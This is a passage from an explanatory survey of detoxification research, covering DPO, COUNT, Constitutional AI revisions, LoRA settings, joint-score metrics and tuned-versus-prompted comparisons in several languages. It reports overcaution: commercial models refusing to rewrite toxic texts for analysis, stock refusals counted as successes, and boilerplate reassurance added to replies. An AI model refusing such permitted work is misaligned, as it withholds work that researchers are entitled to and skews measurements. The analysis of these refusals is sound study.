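The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after some training the safe text has a log-ratio of +2 and the toxic text −3, with β at 0.1. The safe text is now about seven times as likely as it was under the original model, and the toxic text about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, which σ turns into 0.622, so the loss is 0.474. Updates shrink as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly change it less.

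The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, even though the safe text would then be less likely than before training. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to produce either text and more likely to produce something that appears in neither.

DPO doesn't remove the style problem either. Words that the two halves of a pair share tend to contribute similar amounts to both log-ratios, so their contributions partly cancel, which is an advantage over the supervised loss. But any consistent difference between the halves, including a stock opening or a cheerful tone, can widen the gap between the log-ratios.

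DPO can train a model to rewrite toxic text or to produce less toxic text itself, depending on the prompt. If the prompt is an instruction followed by the toxic text, the model learns to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues instead used a ToxiGen statement as the prompt and had the model continue it. When the continuation contained a word from a list of warning signs, such as "lazy" or "stupid", the model judged whether the text was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. They used the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Because the prompt contains no request for a rewrite, this trains the model's own writing, and it made toxic continuations rarer.

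But the rewriting prompt also imposes a strong style, because it specifies language that focuses on "growth and potential rather than criticism". In its first demonstration, students described as lazy become students who "may benefit from additional motivation and support". If the rewrites follow these examples, the preferred texts will sound gentle and encouraging, and DPO will reward that tone along with the absence of abuse.

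The source of the pairs also matters because DPO works best when both answers are things the reference model might plausibly have written. When the answers come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues had less need to do this because the model wrote both answers in each pair. ParaDetox pairs come from social media users and crowd workers, whose sentences may be unlike anything a chatbot would write.

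### COUNT and the penalty for copying

*COUNT* (Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues, 2023) addresses detoxifiers' failure to change the toxic text they are given. It uses BART, a model pretrained to reconstruct its input. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on rewrite pairs, BART still repeated "thank you, for acknowledging your own stupidity!" word for word. The supervised loss rewards the safe rewrite but has no separate penalty for copying.

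An older technique called unlikelihood training adds one:

*L* = −log [1 − *p*(copy)]

A toxic sentence and its safe rewrite usually share most of their words, so the penalty for copying the toxic sentence can fall without the toxic word becoming less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BART gives the shared words a combined probability of 0.5, the toxic word 0.6 and its safe replacement 0.2. The probability of copying is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the penalty is 0.36. Halving the probability of the shared words would cut the penalty to 0.16 and leave the toxic word's probability at 0.6. It would also make the safe rewrite less likely, whereas the supervised loss is meant to make it more likely.

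COUNT compares the two outputs directly:

*L* = −log { *p*(safe rewrite) / [*p*(safe rewrite) + *p*(copy)] }

With the same numbers, the safe rewrite has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the fraction is 0.1 / 0.4 and the loss is 1.39. Halving the probability of the shared words gives 0.05 / 0.2, and the loss stays at 1.39. The loss falls only when the safe word becomes more likely relative to the toxic one. Abdollah Pour and colleagues add this term, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the ordinary supervised loss. Training then needs two probability calculations per pair instead of one.

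COUNT's comparison is the DPO loss with β set to 1, no reference model, and a copy of the input as the rejected text. Without a reference model, COUNT relies on its supervised loss to keep the output sensible. If nothing limits the penalty on rejected text, a model can learn to produce nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the log-probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, without DPO's weighting. Log-probability has no lower limit, so the model could always gain by pushing the rejected answers down further. When they asked it to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote the word "when" over and over.

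Abdollah Pour and colleagues tested the three losses on ParaDetox and on APPDIA, a set of about 2,000 Reddit comments rewritten by sociolinguistics experts. On ParaDetox, a classifier judged 91% of COUNT's outputs non-toxic, compared with 89% for the supervised loss and 87% with the unlikelihood penalty. On APPDIA, the figures were 85%, 69% and 80%, in the same order. Similarity to the original fell from 0.91 with the supervised loss to 0.85 with COUNT. The researchers consider this drop reasonable because these comments need heavier rewriting.

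COUNT raised the product of the non-toxicity, similarity and fluency scores from 0.71 to 0.74 on ParaDetox and from 0.60 to 0.68 on APPDIA. But an earlier system based on T5, another text-to-text model, scored 0.70 on APPDIA, so the choice of model can matter as much as the loss.

Individual outputs show the penalty's effect. One comment ended by calling somebody a loser, with an expletive. The supervised model removed the expletive and kept "What a loser," while COUNT produced "What a person," which drops the insulting noun but is still contemptuous and sounds unnatural. In another case, a question about whether sleeping with somebody counts as cheating became one about not talking to somebody. The researchers say automatic metrics are unlikely to catch a similar failure, in which a vague pronoun hides a crude phrase. COUNT pushes the model to change the toxic word, but only the safe rewrites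 guide what replaces it.

Zhang and colleagues later adapted COUNT to a small Llama model. On prompts from ParaDetox, the share of toxic outputs fell from 9.2% to 6.6%, close to the 6.4% they achieved with DPO on pairs that the model had generated from the same dataset.

### Constitutional AI: training on the revision as an answer

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, describes a related design in which a model improves its own answers by rewriting them. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts intended to provoke harmful replies. In one example, the model is asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and recommends an app. When told to criticise its answer, it notes that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When told to revise the answer accordingly, it advises against hacking and warns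 of legal trouble.

Bai and colleagues then removed the first answer, the critique and the instructions. The training example consists of the original request followed directly by the revised answer. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on these examples with supervised learning, which raises

*p*(revised answer | request).

This is the probability that matters in open-ended generation. The rewriting task trains a model to correct harmful text it is given, while training on the revisions trains it to produce the corrected answer directly, without a harmful draft.

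The researchers used 182,831 provocative prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The model revised each answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and the training set included the revisions from every round. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when asked for a revision directly, without a critique first. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers also collected two answers from the helpful model to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts and mixed these into the training data. Most rewrite datasets don't include ordinary prompts with answers, since even SR_LLM's harmless texts are inputs for rewriting, not questions to answer.

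Crowd workers who talked to the resulting models found them less harmful but also less helpful than the model trained only for helpfulness. A model trained with human feedback on both qualities was more helpful and less harmful than the resulting models. Bai and colleagues treat the revision stage mainly as preparation for a second stage, reinforcement learning, which improved the results considerably.

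Changing the format does not prevent overfitting to style. If the revised answers share a tone of gentle disapproval, the model can learn to use that tone by default whenever a prompt looks provocative. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained too long during reinforcement learning. The model began to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

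Most existing rewrite pairs don't fit this format, because a Reddit comment is not an answer to a request. Researchers would have to write or generate a plausible prompt for each pair. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the prompt that led to each toxic continuation.

### LoRA and the SR_LLM recipe

Whichever loss they choose, researchers also have to decide which weights to train. Updating all of them takes a great deal of memory, because the training software stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method. It leaves the original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds an update made from two thin matrices:

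*W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* = *AB*ᵀ

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *A* and *B* each have *d* rows and only *r* columns, where *r* is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 inputs and outputs as a typical matrix size. Full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million weights in a matrix that size, while LoRA at rank 64 trains 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288, about 3% as many. On GPT-3, the original LoRA paper reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory.

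Raza and colleagues trained SR_LLM with QLoRA, a quantized version of LoRA that stores each fixed weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This reduces the storage for an 8-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. The added matrices stay at higher precision because training changes them in many tiny steps.

The recipe uses rank 64, a scaling constant (alpha) of 16 and dropout of 0.2. Standard LoRA software multiplies the update by alpha divided by the rank, which here is a quarter. Dropout sets a random fifth of the values entering the added matrices to zero at each training step, which makes the model less likely to rely on any one of them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 0.0002. One epoch took about 50 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 0.53 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Raza and colleagues then merged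 the added matrices into the original weights to produce a standalone model.

These settings guard mainly against memorising individual pairs. The recipe also includes early stopping, which checks performance at regular intervals and ends training after three checks without improvement. If those checks use held-out pairs from the same annotators, a model that is learning the annotators' phrasing will keep improving on them, and training will continue. A low rank doesn't give much protection either, because a uniform change of tone is simple and 64 columns are probably more than enough to express it.

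For MBIAS, Raza and colleagues kept the rank, alpha and dropout but trained more gently and for longer:

| | SR_LLM | MBIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Several Llama models | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Epochs | 1 | 2 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 in the text, 8 in the settings table |
| Reported time on one A100 | About 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

MBIAS's second epoch does not make up for its lower learning rate. Both models use versions of the AdamW optimiser, which typically moves each trainable weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. SR_LLM's 13,999 training texts make 875 batches of 16, so a weight could move by up to about 0.175 in total. MBIAS has at most 8,500 training texts, so the limit over two epochs is about 0.02 with batches of 16, or 0.04 with batches of 8. By this rough measure, SR_LLM's training could move the weights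 four to eight times as far.

The reported running times are less informative, because both papers give the same 50 minutes and 0.53 kilowatt-hours despite using different models, datasets and numbers of epochs. That could be a coincidence, or one paper may have reused the other's figures.

Comparing these two models can't show whether a model trained with the gentler recipe picks up less of the house style, because they start from different base models and learn from safe texts with different origins. A fair test would train the same model on the same pairs at both learning rates.

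## Scoring the rewrites and comparing with prompting

Detoxification studies usually give a rewrite three separate scores, for being harmless, for keeping the writer's meaning and for reading naturally.

### The three scores and the joint score

Non-toxicity is the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic, or the average probability it assigns to that label. Papers often call it style transfer accuracy because they treat detoxification as a change of style. Similarity measures how close the embedding of the rewrite is to that of the original. The fluency score comes from a grammar classifier or from a model that compares the rewrite with a human-written one.

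A rewrite can do well on one of these and still be useless, so researchers combine them. The usual joint score, *J*, multiplies the three for each text and then averages over all *n* texts:

*J* = (1/*n*) Σ (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

If a hypothetical rewrite scores 0.9 for non-toxicity, 0.7 for similarity and 0.8 for fluency, the product is 0.504. Some papers on style transfer instead use the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, or 0.796. A reader who compares 0.504 in one paper with 0.796 in another could mistake the difference in formula for a large improvement.

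The choice can also change which system wins. If one rewriter's product is 0.4 on every text, and another's is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest, averaging the products puts the second ahead, 0.50 to 0.40. Averaging the cube roots puts the first ahead, 0.74 to 0.50, because taking the cube root raises middling scores but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

A paper's description does not always make clear which version of the joint score it used. *DETOXIFY-IT* (De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the first Italian rewrite dataset, calls its joint score a mean, but its formula multiplies the three component scores. The published numbers fit the formula. Unchanged toxic texts score 0.421, 0.941 and 0.807, which multiply to 0.32, and the paper reports a joint score of 0.323.

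The scores also differ in what they compare the rewrite with. TextDetox is a yearly competition in which teams detoxify the same sentences and the organisers score the results. In 2025, the organisers changed the similarity score to include the human-written reference as well as the original (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*). *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) gives the weights as 0.4 for the original and 0.6 for the reference. The fluency score, borrowed from machine translation, also uses the reference.

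Two of the three scores therefore reward a system for writing like the annotators, whether or not its rewrites are any safer.

### Copies, stock sentences and refusals

A system that returns every text unchanged gets a perfect score for similarity to the original. A system that answers every stereotype with "Such generalizations are harmful" gets a perfect score for non-toxicity, and probably for fluency. Multiplying the scores should expose both systems, because a zero on any score makes the product zero.

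In practice the scores are seldom close to zero. Dementieva and colleagues included a system that copies its input among their baselines, the simple methods that entrants were meant to beat. Averaged over nine languages, its joint score was 0.475, compared with 0.637 for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. A joint score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for copying.

The scoring worked badly in Amharic, where copying the toxic sentences unchanged scored 0.461, higher than GPT-4 (0.412) and the competition's overall leader, Dang and D'Elia's system (0.446). The toxicity classifier gave the unchanged sentences 0.73 for non-toxicity, so editing them could gain little. But the leader's low score was partly deserved, because Dang and D'Elia found that about 30% of a sample of 150 Amharic outputs were ungrammatical or meaningless.

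A stock sentence is harder to catch with embedding similarity if it mentions the right topic. For example, "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields" contradicts the claim that women are worse at STEM, but it may still get a fairly high similarity score because the two sentences are about nearly the same subject and embeddings depend heavily on subject matter.

Refusals cause a similar problem. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is polite and grammatical, so a toxicity classifier counts it as a success. Suppose a model refuses 30 texts out of 100 and leaves 7 of the other 70 toxic. If a study counts all 100 outputs, it will report that 7% are toxic, but the rate among actual rewrites is 10%. Another model that attempts all 100 texts and leaves 9 toxic will look worse, even though it produced 91 clean rewrites and the first model produced only 63.

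Researchers should report refusals separately or count them as failures. They can also try to prevent refusals. When Alimova and colleagues tested commercial models on Tatar, they explained in the prompt that the input was for analysis and added, "Do not block the content; your task is to sanitize it."

### Why the baseline should be a prompted model

Researchers choose the original texts because they are toxic, so almost any edit will make them less toxic. De Ruvo and colleagues raised non-toxicity from 0.421 to 0.740 just by deleting the words on a list of Italian obscenities. Many papers still present the fall in toxicity between the originals and the rewrites as the effect of fine-tuning.

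A language model that already follows instructions is a much better editor than a word list. To measure how much fine-tuning adds, the fine-tuned model should therefore be compared with the same model before fine-tuning, prompted with a clear instruction and a few example pairs from the training set. Both should get the same number of attempts, because a system that writes many candidates and keeps the best will beat one that writes a single answer.

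The effect of tuning is then

(toxicity with a prompt) − (toxicity after tuning),

and the toxicity of the original texts drops out. Both of the debiasing models, MBIAS and SR_LLM, look much less impressive by this measure.

### MBIAS against untuned Mistral

Raza and colleagues tested MBIAS on texts from their own dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. Besides bias and toxicity, they report three measures of how well the rewrites preserve the original content. Knowledge retention is the share of rewrites that lose no information, faithfulness is the share of claims that agree with the original, and relevancy is the share of statements that are relevant to it.

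| | Biased | Toxic | Knowledge retention | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 32.21% | 40.09% | – | – | – |
| Reference rewrites | 17.43% | 14.53% | 82.35% | 77.91% | 87.50% |
| Llama 2 7B, two examples | 18.68% | 21.78% | 81.69% | 77.63% | 85.64% |
| Mistral 7B, two examples | 6.63% | 4.50% | 82.32% | 79.62% | 88.34% |
| MBIAS (tuned Mistral 7B) | 9.49% | 8.71% | 88.46% | 82.54% | 84.02% |

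MBIAS reduced bias from 32.21% to 9.49% and toxicity from 40.09% to 8.71%. But untuned Mistral with two examples in its prompt reached 6.63% and 4.50%, which Raza and colleagues acknowledge were the lowest figures. Compared with this prompted model, which is the fair baseline, fine-tuning left about 3 percentage points more bias and 4 more toxicity.

This may be because the reference rewrites were themselves flawed. The judge called 17.43% of them biased and 14.53% toxic, so a model that imitated them perfectly would do worse than the prompted one. MBIAS falls between untuned Mistral and the references on both measures, as expected if training moved it part of the way towards the references.

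MBIAS did beat the prompted model on knowledge retention, by 88.46% to 82.32%, and on faithfulness. Imitation of the references can't explain this, because they scored only 82.35% and 77.91% on the two measures. Perhaps MBIAS edits more lightly than the prompted model, and so keeps more of the information but also more of the bias. That may suit some uses, such as softening readers' comments in a newspaper without changing their content.

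The results also depend on the prompt. Raza and colleagues tried a second prompted version of Mistral, also with two examples, which scored 11.4% for bias and 8.00% for toxicity. MBIAS's bias score falls between those of the two prompted versions, so whether tuning or prompting looks better could depend on which prompt the researchers wrote.

The judge, GPT-4, is also a problem. Raza and colleagues picked the original texts for their bias, yet it classified only 32% of them as biased. Either GPT-4 missed most of the bias or many of the texts had little to remove.

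They also ran MBIAS on 430 ToxiGen statements and report that bias fell, for example, from 90.45% to 1.47% for statements about mental disability and from 92.60% to 27.69% for statements about women. These falls seem to compare toxicity scores from before rewriting with bias scores from after it. All 13 starting figures match, to two decimal places, figures in the SR_LLM paper, where they are toxicity scores from a classifier trained on ToxiGen. The figures after rewriting are GPT-4's judgements of bias. The test also has no prompted baseline.

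### SR_LLM against four prompted Llamas

The SR_LLM experiments allow a better comparison because Raza and colleagues tested four versions of Llama both with a two-example prompt and after fine-tuning. They used their own test set as well as ToxiGen and BOLD, a collection of 7,200 texts based on Wikipedia. The figures below are percentages of outputs that Perspective API rated as toxic.

| Model | Own test set, prompted | Own test set, tuned | ToxiGen, prompted | ToxiGen, tuned | BOLD, prompted | BOLD, tuned |
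|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.05 | 6.01 | 14.88 | 4.40 | 17.04 | 7.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.92 | 5.90 | 8.95 | 4.00 | 7.20 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.75 | 5.75 | 8.10 | 3.90 | 6.90 | 6.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.60 | 5.50 | 7.85 | 3.75 | 6.50 | 6.80 |

Tuning cut the toxicity of Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, by more than half on every test. It made almost no difference for the three newer models on the researchers' own test set or on BOLD. With Llama 3.2, which Raza and colleagues chose for their later experiments, the tuned model scored 5.50 against 5.60 on their own test set and was slightly worse on BOLD, at 6.80 against 6.50.

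A difference of 0.1 percentage points is only four to six texts and could easily be chance. The BOLD figures deserve little weight in any case, because Perspective rated 59% of the original texts toxic, which is surprisingly high for material based on an encyclopedia.

The exception is ToxiGen, where tuning Llama 3.2 lowered its score from 7.85 to 3.75, or from about 34 toxic outputs to 16 out of 430, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Two other classifiers also rated the tuned model less toxic. OpenAI's moderation service scored it 4.60, compared with 7.30 for the prompted model, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen scored it lower for all 13 groups.

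This is the paper's best evidence that tuning adds something, because a prompted model might leave ToxiGen's calmly worded prejudice in place. It is still ambiguous, since the training pairs taught SR_LLM to turn stereotypes into positive statements, and a stock rebuttal would pass all three classifiers as easily as a careful rewrite.

The classifiers agree less when the systems differ more. On ToxiGen, Perspective rated 9.29% of GPT-4's outputs toxic and 3.75% of SR_LLM's, but the ToxiGen classifier gave GPT-4 better scores for nine of the 13 groups. Falcon, an older open model, scored 2.36 on Perspective when prompted, lower than any tuned Llama, but OpenAI's service gave it 10.34. Raza and colleagues write that SR_LLM had the lowest scores on every test set, but Falcon's Perspective score was lower.

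#### A baseline from the wrong model

Tuning looks much better in another comparison from the same paper, which is meant to show Llama 3.2 with different numbers of examples, scored by OpenAI's moderation service. With two examples, the service flags 13.05% of outputs on the researchers' own test set as unsafe, compared with 5.92% for SR_LLM. On ToxiGen, the figures are 14.88% and 5.10%.

The main results already contain all four numbers, under different labels. There, 13.05 and 14.88 are Perspective scores for prompted Llama 2, while 5.92 and 5.10 are OpenAI scores for tuned Llama 2. The comparison thus appears to name the wrong model and to set one classifier's scores against another's. These are the OpenAI scores that the main results give for Llama 3.2:

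| | Prompted | Tuned | Gap | Gap in the mislabelled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 5.50 | 5.40 | 0.10 | 7.13 |
| ToxiGen | 7.30 | 4.60 | 2.70 | 9.78 |

On the researchers' own test set, nearly all of the apparent benefit disappears.

The mistake matters for the meaning scores as well as the toxicity scores. In the same comparison, reported knowledge retention is 72.25% for the two-example prompt and 90.18% for SR_LLM. This gap is the paper's main evidence that tuning preserves content better than prompting. It isn't clear which model these figures come from. If they also come from Llama 2, they are weak evidence about newer models.

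The comparison shows that examples are worth including in a prompting baseline. The unsafe share fell from 21.14% with no examples to 13.05% with two, then only to 12.54% with five. Comparing a tuned model only with a prompt without examples would therefore overstate the advantage of tuning over prompting.

In the abstract published in *Machine Learning* in 2025, Raza and colleagues still conclude that SR_LLM surpasses models that rely on prompting alone. The Llama 2 results support this well. For Llama 3.2, the claim holds on ToxiGen but has no real support from the other two test sets.

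### TextDetox 2025

TextDetox 2025 compared tuned and prompted systems on more equal terms. The organisers supplied 400 training pairs in each of nine languages and tested entries on 600 toxic sentences per language. They added six languages without training pairs: Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English).

As Dang and D'Elia note, the task dealt only with explicit insults and obscenities, so the results say little about bias.

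Dementieva and colleagues gave each entry two scores. The automatic score was the product described above. For the second score, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings from the previous year's competition and used it to rate toxicity and similarity on 100 sentences per language.

| System | Method | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, judge | Six new languages, automatic | Six new languages, judge |
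|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | – | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| GemDetox | Tuned Gemma 3 12B, with examples in the prompt | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | Prompted DeepSeek, best of several rewrites | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| mT0 baseline | Tuned on the nine languages | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Three examples | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.578 | 0.718 |
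| GPT-4 baseline | Basic prompt, no examples | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Unchanged copy | – | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

The mT0 baseline, a multilingual text-to-text model tuned on detoxification pairs, scored 0.675 on the nine languages, compared with 0.637 for GPT-4. Dementieva and colleagues conclude that good detoxification still needs either fine-tuning or advanced prompting. MetaDetox used no fine-tuning and finished 0.0002 behind the tuned Gemma model. It gave DeepSeek a few examples, asked it to reason step by step, collected several rewrites and chose the best by similarity and toxicity.

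GPT-4's prompt contained no examples, so its result is a weak test of prompting. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini, given three examples per language, tied with mT0 in the judge's scores and did much better than mT0 on the six new languages.

#### Why the two scores disagree

The ranking of tuned and prompted systems depends on the score used, most clearly in English. Among the organisers' baselines, mT0 had the highest automatic score at 0.727, followed by GPT-4 at 0.708 and OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.688. The judge reversed this order, giving 0.843 to mT0 and 0.893 to o3-mini, which tied for first place among all entries.

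Most of the change comes from the similarity scores. The automatic measure gave o3-mini 0.768 and mT0 0.872, but the judge gave them 0.995 and 0.965. The automatic measure gives higher scores to rewrites closer to the human reference, so the most likely explanation is that o3-mini kept the meaning but worded it differently from the annotators. A model tuned on pairs from similar annotators has an advantage on the automatic measure that is at least partly due to style.

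Kozlovskiy, Tantry and colleagues (2025), in *SVATS at PAN 2025 TextDetox*, report a similar result from their entry. They wrote detailed prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with separate advice for swearing that only expresses emotion and swearing that carries meaning. Neither model beat their tuned models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on the automatic score in most languages, though GPT-4o did in Hindi. They suspect that the large models "over-correct" the irregular spelling and formatting of web comments, and they also found traces of toxicity in some outputs. Over-correction lowers the score against references that keep the writer's irregularities, but many users wouldn't mind it.

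The judge can also be biased. It ranked several systems above the human references in English, which could mean that their rewrites were better or that it gives polished prose higher scores. A judge can also learn patterns specific to the systems whose outputs it trained on. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for detoxification metrics, addresses this by training its judges on outputs from 14 systems and testing them on outputs from six others.

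Training a judge for fluency failed. About 92% of the training examples were labeled "fluent", and the judges learned to give that answer every time. Untrained models also agreed poorly with people on fluency, so Dementieva and colleagues kept the automatic fluency score in both rankings.

#### What tuning added to the leading system

For the leading entry, Dang and D'Elia tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA and also prompted it with step-by-step instructions and the three most similar examples they could find for each input. In their abstract, they attribute a gain of 0.081 in the joint score to the examples, but that comparison also moves from a 4-billion-parameter model to one with 12 billion. With the size fixed at 4 billion, adding examples raised the score by 0.022 on the nine languages and lowered it by 0.015 on the six new ones.

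With step-by-step instructions, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.650 on the nine languages and 0.592 on the new ones. Two later rounds of tuning raised these scores to 0.692 and 0.642 on the development data. This gain of 0.04 to 0.05 was smaller than the gain from using a larger model with examples.

Even that comparison is complicated, because the paper describes generating three candidates and choosing the one with the best joint score against the human reference. In real use, a detoxifier has no such reference, and it is unclear how the method could have worked on test sentences whose references the organisers had withheld.

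Dang and D'Elia also call mT0 a prompt-based baseline with no fine-tuning, and take its strong result as a sign that untuned models perform well. But the organisers say mT0 was fine-tuned on detoxification pairs, so its result supports fine-tuning instead.

### Italian and Tatar

The Italian results in *DETOXIFY-IT* are less clear than its abstract suggests. De Ruvo and colleagues started from a multilingual mT0 model that others had already tuned for detoxification in nine languages, but not Italian. They trained it further on 240 Italian pairs, used 60 more for validation and tested it on 300.

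| | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Closeness to reference wording | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 0.740 | 0.899 | 0.799 | 0.534 |
| mT0 before Italian tuning | 0.770 | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| mT0 after Italian tuning | 0.624 | 0.942 | 0.825 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.657 | 0.497 |

Tuning brought the outputs closer to the human rewrites in meaning and wording, but non-toxicity fell so far that the joint score dropped from 0.542 to 0.493. The tuned model scored level with GPT-4o-mini, which was given no examples, and below the word list.

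De Ruvo and colleagues defend the result by noting that the human rewrites scored only 0.677 for non-toxicity. In their view, the model learned to keep the writer's annoyance and soften the language, as the annotators did. One test sentence opened with a vulgar expression of irritation. The original mT0 model deleted it, while the tuned model replaced it with "Ma che cavolo", a mild expletive. The annotators made a similar substitution in one of the published pairs. The model's rewrite is reasonable, but it also suggests that a model can pick up an annotator's favourite euphemism from a couple of hundred pairs.

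The case for tuning is stronger in Tatar. Alimova and colleagues trained mT0 on the pairs they had translated from Russian and compared their system, Tatoxa, with recent commercial models prompted with four Tatar examples. On the TextDetox sentences, Tatoxa had a joint score of 0.695, compared with 0.636 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.562 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.539 for GPT-5 Chat. Deleting listed words scored 0.579, higher than both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Chat.

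The commercial models removed most of the toxicity but changed too much of the remaining text. GPT-5 Chat's rewrites scored 0.734 for similarity to the original, against 0.859 for Tatoxa's. Alimova and colleagues suggest that the commercial models are too weak in Tatar, especially Tatar slang, to make small edits.

Part of Tatoxa's lead probably comes from generating 180 candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the best combination of non-toxicity and similarity. Both are apparently measured with the same two models that later score the result. Tatoxa's advantage over Gemini is in those two scores, while fluency is almost equal, at 0.811 and 0.805. On a second test set of 701 sentences, its lead over the best commercial model was smaller, with scores of 0.680 and 0.660. A fair test would also select from 180 candidates per sentence for Gemini and Claude.

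### When tuning pays

For English and other widely used languages, a current chat model with a good prompt is the sensible place to start. MetaDetox matched the best tuned system with only a prompt and a way of choosing among several rewrites, and tuning barely improved the newer Llama models on ordinary test data. Alimova and colleagues tested the most recent prompted models in these comparisons. Stronger models have since replaced those, so prompting probably works even better now.

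Tuning is more promising when the base model is weak in the target language, such as Tatar, or when a small model has to replace a large one. Kozlovskiy and colleagues got competitive scores from models that fit on modest hardware, which matters to a website that must process millions of comments or can't send them to an outside company.

Fine-tuning also makes sense when the goal is a consistent house style. A publisher may want its detoxifier to keep misspellings, preserve the writer's annoyance or always use the same euphemisms, and a few hundred consistent pairs can teach such habits. Resemblance to the references is then a fair measure of success, though a poor measure of whether the model has become better at recognising harm.

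When Alimova and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of Russian and English data and tested on Tatar, the scores stopped improving after roughly 5,000 Russian or 7,000 English pairs, and sometimes fell.

Tuning can also teach habits that a prompt would not. After training only on English pairs, some of Kozlovskiy and colleagues' models translated text in other languages into English as they detoxified it. The output was often an accurate, polite translation, but it was useless to someone who wanted a rewrite in Spanish. With a prompted model, a user can quickly change the instruction to address a fault like this, whereas a tuned model may need new data and another round of training.

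A team that already has rewrite pairs can easily test whether tuning is worthwhile. It can put five varied pairs in a prompt, have the untuned model write several candidates for each of a few hundred held-out texts, choose among them with one classifier, and score the chosen rewrites with another. If people can't tell in a blind comparison whether the tuned or the prompted model is better, tuning is worthwhile only if the tuned model's lower running cost justifies it.

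## Checking whether the model's own writing changes

Most of the scores so far are for rewrites. Researchers score a model's continuations before and after training to find out whether training on pairs also changes open-ended generation.

### Pairs that a model makes for itself

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, has a model continue ToxiGen statements and rewrite its own toxic continuations, then trains it on the resulting pairs with DPO.

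Each model first makes its own list of words that signal toxicity. It continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts, flags the toxic expressions in its continuations, and lists the words it flagged most often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Two other models had "not" in their top five, because models also flag longer phrases, such as "are not capable of being civilized", and every word in a flagged phrase is counted.

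The model then continues 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. The software checks each new word against the list, which now has 50 entries. If a word matches, the model judges the text so far. After a rewrite, the model continues from the rewritten version, so one prompt can produce several pairs. Llama 3.1 8B produced 19,333 pairs and Qwen 2.5 7B produced 5,957.

Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with two existing datasets, ParaDetox and the ChatGPT-written pairs from *DetoxLLM*. They tested every model on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts. The figures are the percentage of continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5.

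| Model | Untuned | After ParaDetox | After DetoxLLM data | After self-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

Toxic continuations became rarer in all twelve comparisons, and training on pairs the model made itself always reduced them the most. The worst outputs changed much less. The most toxic continuation from Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.8% before training and 90.6% after training on its own pairs.

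#### Was the comparison fair?

The self-made pairs had two advantages. One is that they came from ToxiGen, as did the test prompts, which were new but mention the same 13 groups in the same machine-written style. ParaDetox consists of social media comments, mostly crude ones, so a model trained on it was tested on unfamiliar material.

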